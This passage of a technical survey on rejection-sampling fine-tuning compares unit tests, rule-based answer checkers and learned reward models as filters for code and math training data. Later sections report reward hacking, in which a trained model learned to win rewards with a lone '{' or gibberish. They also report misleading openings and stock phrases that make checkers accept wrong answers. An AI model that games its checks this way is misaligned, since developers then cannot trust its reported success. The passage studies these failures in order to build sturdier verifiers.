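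| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | Pass |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 | Fail |

The standard Python interpreter stores a small set in eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and chooses a whole number's slot by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in ascending order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. A filter with only the first three tests would keep the function, and fine-tuning would then teach the model to sort before removing repeats. Removing repeats before sorting fixes the mistake.

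### Puzzles that contain their own test

Haluptzok and colleagues avoided the problem of missing tests by using programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short Python function that returns `True` for a correct answer, and a solution is a second function that produces such an answer. In one puzzle, the correct answer is the number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added to it, and the solution returns 174,653 − 50,000. Running the puzzle on the answer shows whether the answer is correct, so there are no untested cases.

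The experiment started from 155 training puzzles. Apart from five examples in the prompt, it used no human-written solutions. Each round had four steps.

1. Show the model a sample of the training puzzles and have it write new ones.
2. Discard duplicates, puzzles that are not valid Python and puzzles with trivial answers, such as a whole number between −10 and 100. This removed about half of the new puzzles.
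3. Have the model attempt each remaining puzzle 128 times, with a limit of one second per attempt, and keep up to 8 distinct correct solutions, choosing the shortest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the puzzles and their solutions.

Haluptzok and colleagues ran two rounds with each of three open GPT-Neo models (125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters). Each model generated 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second. Codex, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers could not fine-tune, also generated a million pairs. The table shows how GPT-Neo-2.7B then performed on 228 test puzzles with 100 attempts at each.

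| Training data for GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pairs | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5% |
| Human-written puzzles with filtered Codex solutions | 635 | 10.5% |
| Filtered pairs from GPT-Neo-125M | 1 million | 15.4% |
| Filtered pairs from GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1 million | 18.9% |
| Filtered pairs from GPT-Neo-2.7B itself | 1 million | 20.6% |
| Unfiltered pairs from Codex | 1 million | 21.5% |
| Filtered pairs from Codex | 1 million | 38.2% |

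Training the model on its own filtered pairs nearly tripled its score, and even pairs from a model one-twentieth its size doubled the score. The only comparison with unfiltered data uses Codex's pairs, so it measures the filter's effect in distillation. Unfiltered pairs raised the score by 14 points, and filtering added another 16.7. Some of the gain from filtering may come from better puzzles rather than correct solutions, because the filter also removes every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, including any impossible ones.

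GPT-Neo-2.7B improved about as much from training on its own filtered pairs as from training on the unfiltered pairs of a far stronger model. Most of that improvement came from the first 25,000 pairs, and a second round with 40 times as many added little. The scores also count a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, so they don't measure how often the first attempt succeeds.

### ReST-EM on APPS

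Most programming problems are written in ordinary language and need separate tests to check solutions. Singh and colleagues used the 2,342 introductory training problems in APPS and sampled 64 programs for each. One version of their method raised accuracy on new APPS problems by 5.6 points for the code version of PaLM 2-S and by 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L. Training on the programs that passed the tests worked substantially better than training on the human-written solutions in APPS, and it improved results on HumanEval.

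Most of the gain came in the first round. Accuracy fell on both APPS and HumanEval in the second round, whereas later rounds on MATH had still helped a little. Singh and colleagues suspect that overfitting was worse on APPS because it has only about a third as many training problems as MATH. False positives are another possible cause, since if some of the programs that passed in the first round were wrong, the second round sampled from a model trained on them. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

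### How often tests accept wrong programs

AlphaCode's developers measured false positives by hand. For each dataset, they chose 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved and examined one passing program per problem.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Incorrect programs | Incorrect or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | Not applicable |
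| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, extended tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These rates are probably much higher than in a normal RFT training set, because the model had up to a million attempts at each problem. Rao and colleagues showed that a success after many failures is more likely to be a false positive. With 50 programs per collection, the 60 percent for APPS has a margin of error of about 14 points.

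To extend the CodeContests tests, AlphaCode's developers made small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems that still had too few tests, but only from the validation and test sets, so the 4 percent false positive rate does not apply to the training problems. On average, the training problems also have fewer than half as many generated tests as the others. Many slow programs passed even the extended tests.

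Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval in a similar way with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote difficult inputs, the tool varied them automatically, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. By their count, the average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on k, and moved two open models above ChatGPT in the ranking. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. A carefully selected subset of about 16 tests per task was nearly as effective as the full set.

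More recent work finds similar gaps in the tests that developers use for training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections for reinforcement learning on code, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of tasks accepted at least one wrong program. The same wrong program passes the same task every time, so these errors do not average out like random noise, and every new round of RFT would accept the program again.

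Adding tests can also cause false negatives. A new test can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but it rejects correct programs if its expected output is wrong or if it checks for something the problem doesn't require. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that generated tests lowered the false-positive rate on 120 of 257 training problems, but on 134 they also rejected some programs that had counted as correct.

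### Tests written by models

Human-written tests are scarce, so developers also use tests written by language models. In a typical pipeline, a model writes a new problem, several candidate solutions and a set of tests, and the filter keeps the solutions that pass. Since no human supplies a reference, a pass shows only that the model's solution agrees with the model's tests.

Such agreement is good evidence if the program and the tests are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But a model that writes both can make the same mistake in each. Suppose it treats the higher of the two middle values as the median of an even number of values. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, its program returns 3 and its test expects 3, so the filter keeps the program, although the median is 2.5.

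*Verification Trap* (2026) demonstrates a related problem by adding a false statement to the prompt, for example that the input list is already sorted. Models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the tests that could expose a program that relied on the statement. The paper studies how to choose among programs at test time, but a training filter with the same tests would miss the same errors.

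Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, varied the parts of such a pipeline to see which ones matter. In most of their experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, programs and tests. They used the results to fine-tune Cohere's Command 7B base model, usually on 70,000 of these programs together with 70,000 public ones and a small amount of other text. They compared three ways of asking for tests:

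- **Minimal.** The model sees only the problem.
- **Structured.** The model also sees a candidate program and the minimal tests, and writes new tests for cases that they miss.
- **Contrastive.** The model sees several candidate programs and writes tests that at least one of them fails.

The table gives the effect of each change on average pass@1 over six benchmarks and three training runs.

| Change | Effect on pass@1 |
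|---|---|
| Structured tests instead of minimal ones | +3 points |
| Contrastive tests instead of structured ones | +1 point |
| Two tests per problem instead of one | +3 points |
| Three or four tests instead of two | Lower |
| Mostly passing programs instead of mostly failing ones, for the same problems | +3 points |
| More hard problems and fewer easy ones | +6 points |

A third test makes the data worse, probably because some model-written tests are wrong. If each test has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a correct program, requiring programs to pass four independent tests rejects 34 percent of the correct ones. Models probably make more mistakes in tests for hard problems, and Gureja and colleagues found that stricter filtering removed more of those problems. Their last comparison suggests that losing hard problems does a lot of harm. Choosing harder problems helped twice as much as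 choosing passing programs, even though the filter in that experiment required programs to pass only 60 percent of the tests.

One way to tolerate wrong tests is to require a program to pass only some of the tests. If one test in five is wrong, a correct program can still pass 80 percent of them. In most of the programming languages that Gureja and colleagues tried, thresholds between 60 and 80 percent worked better than 100 percent. But a program with a real error might also fail only one test in five, so the tests need to be good enough that such programs fail more of them. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70 percent raised the score by 1 point with structured tests and reduced it by 0.5 points with minimal ones.

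A human review supports the claim that the filter discards many correct programs. Experts examined the minimal tests for 300 Python problems and judged only 21 percent of the test sets correct and complete, and another 53.6 percent correct but incomplete. Of the programs that failed the model-written tests, 49 percent passed tests written by junior programmers. Agreement between the model-written and expert tests was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

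Using three different models to write the tests, which should help if shared mistakes are the main weakness, raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 points in JavaScript. Gureja and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guha and colleagues in which filtering with model-written tests did not help.

### Filtering whole sequences of edits

Developers now also apply the method to tasks in real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature. It works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps before it submits a final set of changes, called a patch. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. Two groups of hidden tests then check the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while the pass-to-pass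 tests already pass and check that the patch does not break anything else.

RFT keeps the whole trajectory if the patch passes and discards all of it otherwise. This is a crude choice when one wrong edit can spoil dozens of useful steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, examined 20 failed trajectories by hand and judged at most 24 percent of the steps to be mistakes. Their method, SRFT, therefore keeps failed trajectories but does not train on the steps that a second model labels as harmful. For a trajectory with actions $a_t$, the loss is

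$$-\sum_t w_t \sum_j \log p(a_{t,j} \mid \text{all earlier text}),$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is token $j$ of action $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful steps stay in the text that the model reads, so it can learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing trajectories from SWE-smith, a public set of about 25,000, of which 61 percent had failed. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the steps of the failing ones, which cost \$660. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. This is distillation, because the trajectories came from a stronger model.

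| Training data | Tasks solved | Pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Failing trajectories only (average of three training runs) | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Passing and failing trajectories, all steps | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Passing trajectories only (RFT) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Passing trajectories, and failing ones without harmful steps (SRFT) | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both kinds without harmful steps | 29.4% | 41.2% |

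Most of the improvement did not depend on the filter. Training on failed trajectories alone raised the score from 7.0 to 28.5 percent, probably because the model learned how to use the tools and move around a project. Removing the failures from the mixed set added 2.4 points.

SRFT's 1.3-point advantage over RFT is less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 2.3 points, but retraining with a different random seed changed scores by an average of 1.1 points. SRFT also used twice as many trajectories as RFT, and Slinko and colleagues did not test whether adding more passing trajectories would have worked as well. With seven attempts per task, the two methods solved the same share of tasks.

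Claude's labels were inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, Claude found 28 percent of the harmful ones, and 40 percent of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Removing the steps it flagged in passing trajectories lowered the score from 32.2 to 29.4 percent, which suggests that many of those steps were useful. A more accurate model might therefore improve the method, but the experiment does not test this.

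### Errors in the tests of software projects

The tests in these projects were written to check one particular fix, so they can be a poor measure of other fixes. Before adding a task, people who build collections usually check only that the original code fails the tests and the developers' fix passes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a widely used training collection, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code. To count a false negative, for example, they needed an actual alternative fix that followed the task description but failed the tests.

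Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 percent had a test that rejected correct fixes. One task was to add a warning when a user passes a certain kind of input. The description didn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the original developers wrote. In another task, adding one missing requirement to the description raised successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

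These errors were most common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of the original tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74 percent of the tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. A pass rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is difficult. Methods that draw more samples for hard problems, like the one Tong and colleagues used in mathematics, could use much of their computation here on tasks whose tests reject correct solutions.

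False positives were also common. Among 1,854 different patches that passed, the auditors judged 26.1 percent wrong and could not settle another 37.3 percent. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches judged wrong, and one agreed with the verdict on 10 of them and the other on 12. However, the audit counted a patch as wrong only if it broke existing behaviour, so it missed incomplete fixes.

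The share of false positives stayed between 19 and 36 percent whether the model passed a task's tests in one of eight attempts or in all eight. The earlier formula, which assumes a fixed chance $e$ that an unsound solution passes, does not fit this result. With $e = 0.05$, it gives 37 percent for a task with a pass rate of one in eight, but less than 1 percent for seven in eight. A likely explanation is that $e$ varies widely between tasks. If the tests never check one part of the behaviour and the model usually gets that part wrong, the task looks easy and nearly all its accepted patches are wrong. Models can also pass the tests without solving the task.

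Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, using GRPO rather than RFT. The table shows the share of new tasks the model solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
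| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved did not have the same effect. Neither GRPO nor RFT learns from a task while every sample fails, so flawed tasks matter only if the model occasionally solves them. From the task with the required warning, RFT would keep only the patches that happened to use the right sentence. This may do less damage than GRPO, which also lowers the probability of correct patches that the tests reject, but Zhang and colleagues did not test RFT.

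The extra tests against false positives made no detectable difference. They caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training, and they covered 143 of the 512 tasks. The benchmarks may also be unable to show an improvement, because their own tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches could get the same score.

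## Correctness filters and learned reward models compared

In mathematics, a correctness filter checks only the final answer, so it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A learned reward model takes the steps into account and can score a solution without a reference answer. But it needs its own training data and its scores are sometimes wrong, and ranking many candidates by score tends to select solutions it overrates.

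In the usual method of selecting with a reward model, as described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers sample several completions for each prompt, rank them by score, and fine-tune the starting model on the top ones. According to the book, the literature documents few of the practical details, such as which prompts to use and how to choose the reward model.

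### Three selectors on GSM8K

The most direct comparison is by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K for up to five rounds. In each round, the model sampled solutions to the training problems at a temperature of 1.0, a selector chose among them, and fine-tuning on the chosen solutions produced the next model. They tried three selectors:

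- **Answer filter.** The model writes 96 solutions per problem, and the filter keeps solutions with the right final answer. Uesato and colleagues call this "Final-Answer RL", but it is RFT repeated over several rounds.
- **ORM selection.** The model writes 96 solutions per problem, and only the one with the highest ORM score enters the training set.
- **PRM selection.** The model writes 96 versions of the first step, the PRM picks the best one, and the model continues from it with 96 versions of the next step. This ends at a final answer or after 15 steps, so a single solution can require 1,440 candidate steps.

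Both reward models are language models that output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The ORM's training labels mark every step in a solution as correct if the final answer was right, and as incorrect otherwise. The PRM's labels come from people, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

Some runs started from the pre-trained model with five worked examples in the prompt, and others from a model already fine-tuned on GSM8K's human solutions. The table gives error rates on the test problems. In the "Reward model" columns, the model writes 96 solutions, a reward model scores each one, and the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score is selected. The trace error is measured on the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

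| Start and selector | Final-answer error, greedy | Final-answer error, most common of 96 | Final-answer error, reward model | Trace error, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 54.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% | Not reported |
| Prompted, answer filter | 36.4% | 23.8% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted, ORM selection | 31.5% | 18.8% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, no further training | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
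| Human solutions, answer filter | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, ORM selection | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, PRM selection | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last row uses the PRM at test time, and the other rows use an ORM.

ORM selection gave lower final-answer error than the answer filter for both starting points and every way of choosing an answer. This is surprising because the ORM only estimates what the answer filter checks directly. PRM selection was no better than ORM selection and did 3.2 points worse with greedy decoding, although it used human labels and many more candidates.

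On its own, the answer filter cut the prompted model's greedy error by a third, even with sampling at a higher temperature than the 0.5 and 0.7 that had harmed GPT-J in STaR. This supports the earlier explanation that sampling does more harm when the starting model is weak.

### Why the ORM learned to check steps

To find out what the ORM had learned, Uesato and colleagues compared its judgments of 913 steps from 162 solutions with two sets of labels. The ORM agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time.

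Part of this gap is expected. If a solution first goes wrong in its fourth step, the ORM's labels mark the first three steps as incorrect too. A model given only those three steps has no reliable sign that a mistake will follow, so its best prediction is often "correct", which matches the human label.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ORM also agreed more with the human labels on the last step, when it had the complete solution as input. At that point the two labels differ only for false positives, such as Sample D from the sticker problem, which uses the wrong pack size but gets the right answer.

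An ORM's training can explain why it might still give D a low score. The training loss is lowest when the score equals the probability of a right answer, given what the model can detect in the text. Suppose 1,000 training solutions use a wrong quantity from the problem, and 50 of them reach the right answer by luck and are labelled correct. If the ORM can detect the wrong quantity but cannot distinguish the lucky cases, the score that minimises the loss is 0.05 for all 1,000.

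To judge whether a final answer is correct, the outcome reward model (ORM) would have to solve the problem itself and compare answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it finds recognising a correct step easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. On a question with two options, half of all guesses pass, so the labels would be much weaker evidence of correct reasoning. A stronger ORM might also learn to work out the answer, and would then behave more like the answer filter.

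### How well the comparison holds up

The lower trace error is less certain than it looks, because raters often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was only 0.34). For each model, two raters checked solutions with correct final answers to 200 problems, and the trace error is the average over raters.

| Prompted model trained with | Both raters found an error | At least one rater found an error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
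| Answer filter | 2.1% | 22.8% | 12.4% |
| ORM selection | 2.6% | 8.4% | 5.5% |

ORM selection did no better than the answer filter on errors that both raters found. Its entire advantage comes from solutions that one rater accepted and the other rejected. Uesato and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how subtle a wrong step can be when the final answer is right. Alternatively, ORM selection may have produced clearer solutions, which gave raters fewer reasons to object. Raters objected less often to the ORM-selected solutions, but this is weak evidence that those solutions contained fewer definite mistakes.

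The final-answer results do not depend on raters, but the two prompted runs differed in more than the selection method. The answer filter kept every correct solution, so most of its training data came from easy problems. ORM selection kept one solution per problem, the best of 96, so it was also much stricter.

The runs that started from human solutions remove the first of these differences, because their answer filter kept one randomly chosen correct solution per problem. ORM selection still lowered the greedy error by 3.8 points, so the balance between easy and hard problems does not explain its advantage. The trace errors were nearly the same, at 3.7 and 3.4 percent, but the ORM had reranked both models' solutions at test time, which may have hidden a difference due to training.

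Uesato and colleagues did not separate the effect of the ORM's scores from the effect of strict selection. That would require one run that keeps the highest-scored correct solution and another that applies an equally strict but uninformative rule, such as keeping the shortest.

The experiments used only one training set, and the advantage did not carry over to harder problems. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, the models that started from human solutions had error rates of 63.3 percent with the answer filter and 63.2 percent with ORM selection.

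### V-STaR's verifier

V-STaR selects training solutions with a correctness filter and uses a learned verifier to choose among answers at test time. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds, drawing 16 solutions per problem in each round.

The verifier learns from pairs of a correct solution $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ to the same problem, using DPO. If $V$ is the verifier, $G$ is a generator fine-tuned on the original training data and $\beta$ is a constant, the loss is

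$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{V(y^+ \mid x)}{G(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{V(y^- \mid x)}{G(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes correct solutions more probable under $V$, and incorrect ones less probable, than they were under $G$. The verifier then ranks new solutions by $V(y \mid x)$, the probability that it would write them itself.

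Hosseini and colleagues measure the result with best-of-$k$, the chance that the top-ranked of $k$ solutions is correct. They draw $N$ solutions and rank them by score, with the highest first. If $b_i$ is 1 when the solution in place $i$ is correct and 0 when it is wrong, best-of-$k$ is

$$\left[\, \sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1} b_i \binom{N-i}{k-1} \right] \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

The sum counts the groups of $k$ whose top-ranked solution is correct, and the last term counts all groups of $k$. Suppose four solutions, from highest to lowest score, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The top-ranked solution is correct in four of the six possible pairs, so best-of-2 is 67 percent. Pass@2 is 83 percent, because five of the six pairs contain a correct solution. The difference comes from the one pair in which the verifier scores a wrong solution above a correct one.

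With 64 candidates per test problem, V-STaR was 6 to 17 points more accurate in mathematics and 4 to 12 points more accurate in code than earlier self-training and verification methods. Some of these comparisons favour V-STaR because the self-training methods had only one attempt per problem. But V-STaR also beat a verifier that had 64 candidates and was trained on solutions from a single, fixed generator. On GSM8K, it was more accurate than choosing the most common answer.

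The DPO verifier also outperformed an ORM that Hosseini and colleagues trained on the same data. On GSM8K, the ORM could not make good use of more than four candidates. Both verifiers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so the result may not apply to ORMs with all parameters trained, like the one Uesato and colleagues used.

### Adding the verifier to the training filter

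Hosseini and colleagues also tried the verifier as a second training filter, after the unit tests. For each MBPP problem, they sampled 64 programs, removed those that failed the tests and kept the eight with the highest verifier scores. After three rounds, the generator scored 46.34 percent on pass@1 and 53.2 percent on best-of-64. They concluded that the verifier did not help substantially on this task and left it out of the training loop.

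This result is compatible with the gains from ORM selection on GSM8K because the two verifiers were used differently. Uesato and colleagues used an ORM in place of the answer filter. Hosseini and colleagues applied their verifier only to programs that had passed the tests, which had already removed most of the wrong ones.

The type of problem probably matters too. In mathematics, an ORM can reject a solution that has the right answer but a wrong step. An MBPP program has no separate rationale, and the tests run all of it. The tests still miss some mistakes, but a verifier trained on their results is unlikely to catch them. If the tests for a problem never include an unsorted list, programs that fail only on unsorted lists are labeled correct in the verifier's training data.

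Choosing the top eight could even do harm if they are all variations of one program, since Yuan and colleagues found that gains depended partly on distinct solutions. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, and Hosseini and colleagues tried this filter on only one dataset.

The two studies do agree that a reward model helps more at test time than during training. For Uesato and colleagues' model fine-tuned on human solutions, choosing answers by ORM score instead of taking the most common answer lowered the error from 22.3 to 14.8 percent. Training with ORM selection then lowered it by only another 2.1 points. A correctness filter already provides most of the reward model's information during training, but it can't be used at test time because there is no reference answer.

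A reward model's score can also show when a model should decline to answer. When Uesato and colleagues let a model skip the 30 percent of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent.

### How selection exploits a reward model's errors

A reward model that is accurate on most solutions can still score a wrong one above a correct one. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a reward model that scored the correct solution higher in 98.89 percent of 14,181 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write wrong solutions with high scores. In one example, the second model's wrong solution scored 3.34, the correct solution scored 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13.

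Di and colleagues trained the second model to produce such solutions, so the example shows that they exist but not how often a model would write one by chance. Even without such training, a small error rate per candidate can make a mistake likely when there are many candidates. Suppose a hard problem has one correct solution among 96 samples. If each of the 95 wrong ones independently had a 1.11 percent chance of outscoring it, at least one would do so 65 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a correct solution that outscores one wrong solution is likely to outscore others.

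Selecting the top-scoring sample can also spread an error from one round to the next. Suppose that 0.1 percent of samples are wrong but contain a phrase that always gets the highest score. With 96 samples per problem, 9.2 percent of problems will have at least one such sample, and top-score selection will choose it. If the next model then uses the phrase in 9.2 percent of its samples, practically every problem will have one, and nearly all of the second training set will contain the phrase. A pass/fail filter that accepts these samples and half of all others would put the phrase in only 0.2 percent of the first training set.

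Retraining the ORM between rounds can interrupt this process, because the new samples with the phrase would have wrong answers and the ORM would learn to score them low. Uesato and colleagues retrained the ORM after every round in the runs that started from the prompted model, but kept it fixed in the runs that started from human solutions because retraining had made little difference in early tests.

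Reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to find such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect rewards. In one, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71 to 31 percent when it trained on a PRM's scores. In another, a model lost 43 percent of the reward it had gained from a PRM when researchers rephrased its solutions, so much of the gain had come from style. A single round of RFT should be less exposed because it draws all its samples before the model can adapt to the reward model. Repeated rounds with a fixed reward model are closer to reinforcement learning.

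Reward models can also reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

### Rule-based answer checkers

Answer checkers also make mistakes, even though they have a reference answer to compare with. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four mathematical training sets. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14 percent of the right answers on average, and 22 percent on the hardest set.

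The false-negative rate was higher for solutions from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers are harder for the rules to compare. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted only 47 percent of correct answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The checker most often rejected correct solutions because of words in the answer, formatting, or different notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

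This 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected solutions, and the share of correct solutions that the checker rejects can be much smaller. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the checker rejects all 100 wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. The 45 right answers it rejects are then 31 percent of the 145 rejected answers.

In RFT, occasional false negatives only mean drawing more samples. The checker does more damage when it rejects every correct solution to a problem, because the problem then drops out of the training set. Xu and colleagues observed this during reinforcement learning on 5,000 hard problems with eight samples each. At one point early in training, the checker rejected all eight samples for 50 percent of the problems, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35 percent.

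Many of these errors have simple causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. The best checker accepted 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers and the worst 53.8 percent. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9 percent of the answers. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could make the checker reject it. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for real solutions.

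Xin also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. One checker accepts a number $a$ if it is close enough to the reference $g$:

$$|a - g| \leq 10^{-4}\,|g|$$

A relative tolerance of 0.0001 allows a difference of 0.0018 when the reference answer is 18, which is harmless, but a difference of 1 when it is 10,000, so 10,001 passes. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more.

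### Model-based answer checkers

A language model can also compare a solution's answer with the reference answer. It can recognise that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same without a rule for converting units, but it accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

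Models can also learn to exploit learned checkers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to judge answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. They then used it as part of the reward for training another model. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to get rewards by writing a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text.

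Huang and colleagues then tested how often such tricks made different checkers accept a wrong answer to 471 problems.

| Checker | Misleading opening | Explanation in place of an answer | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.8% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a checker | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
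| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The fine-tuned checker was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers but easier to fool with three of the four tricks. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will hold up when used as a training reward. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was the hardest to fool in most cases. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a misleading answer can influence a checker's written reasoning, and xVerify-3B writes none. When they used xVerify-3B as a training reward, its judgments stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

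A larger model is not always a safe checker. Qwen2.5-72B resisted the tricks in the table, but in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and stock opening phrases made it accept wrong answers 66.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. The two studies presumably differ in their prompts and exact phrases, so a low rate in one test does not show that a checker is safe in general. All of these are older models.

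In a single round of RFT, the model has had no chance to learn tricks for getting wrong solutions past a model-based checker, so the wrong solutions that pass would mostly do so by accident. On problems the model cannot solve, however, these would be the only solutions that pass.

### Combined filters

Accepting a solution that passes either of the two checks gives fewer false negatives but more false positives than using one check alone. Requiring it to pass both has the opposite effect. The following table applies both rules to the MATH-500 error rates above, assuming the two checkers err independently.

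| Filter | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model only | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Pass either check | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Pass both checks | 24.9% | 0% |

Accepting an answer that passes either a rule-based check or a language model's check is useful only if the language model seldom accepts wrong answers. Huang and colleagues used this kind of filter in reinforcement learning, with the language model reviewing only the answers the rules had rejected. On fixed test data, the combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers than the rules alone, and over 98 percent of the answers it accepted were right.

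Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 percent accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks when trained with rules alone, and 57.3 percent when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reviewed the answers the rules rejected. This review added 25.7 percent to the training time. With the fine-tuned version of the same checker, which Qwen2.5-7B learned to manipulate, the average was only 55.6 percent. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. On science questions, where the rules miss more right answers, combining the rules with a model checker raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

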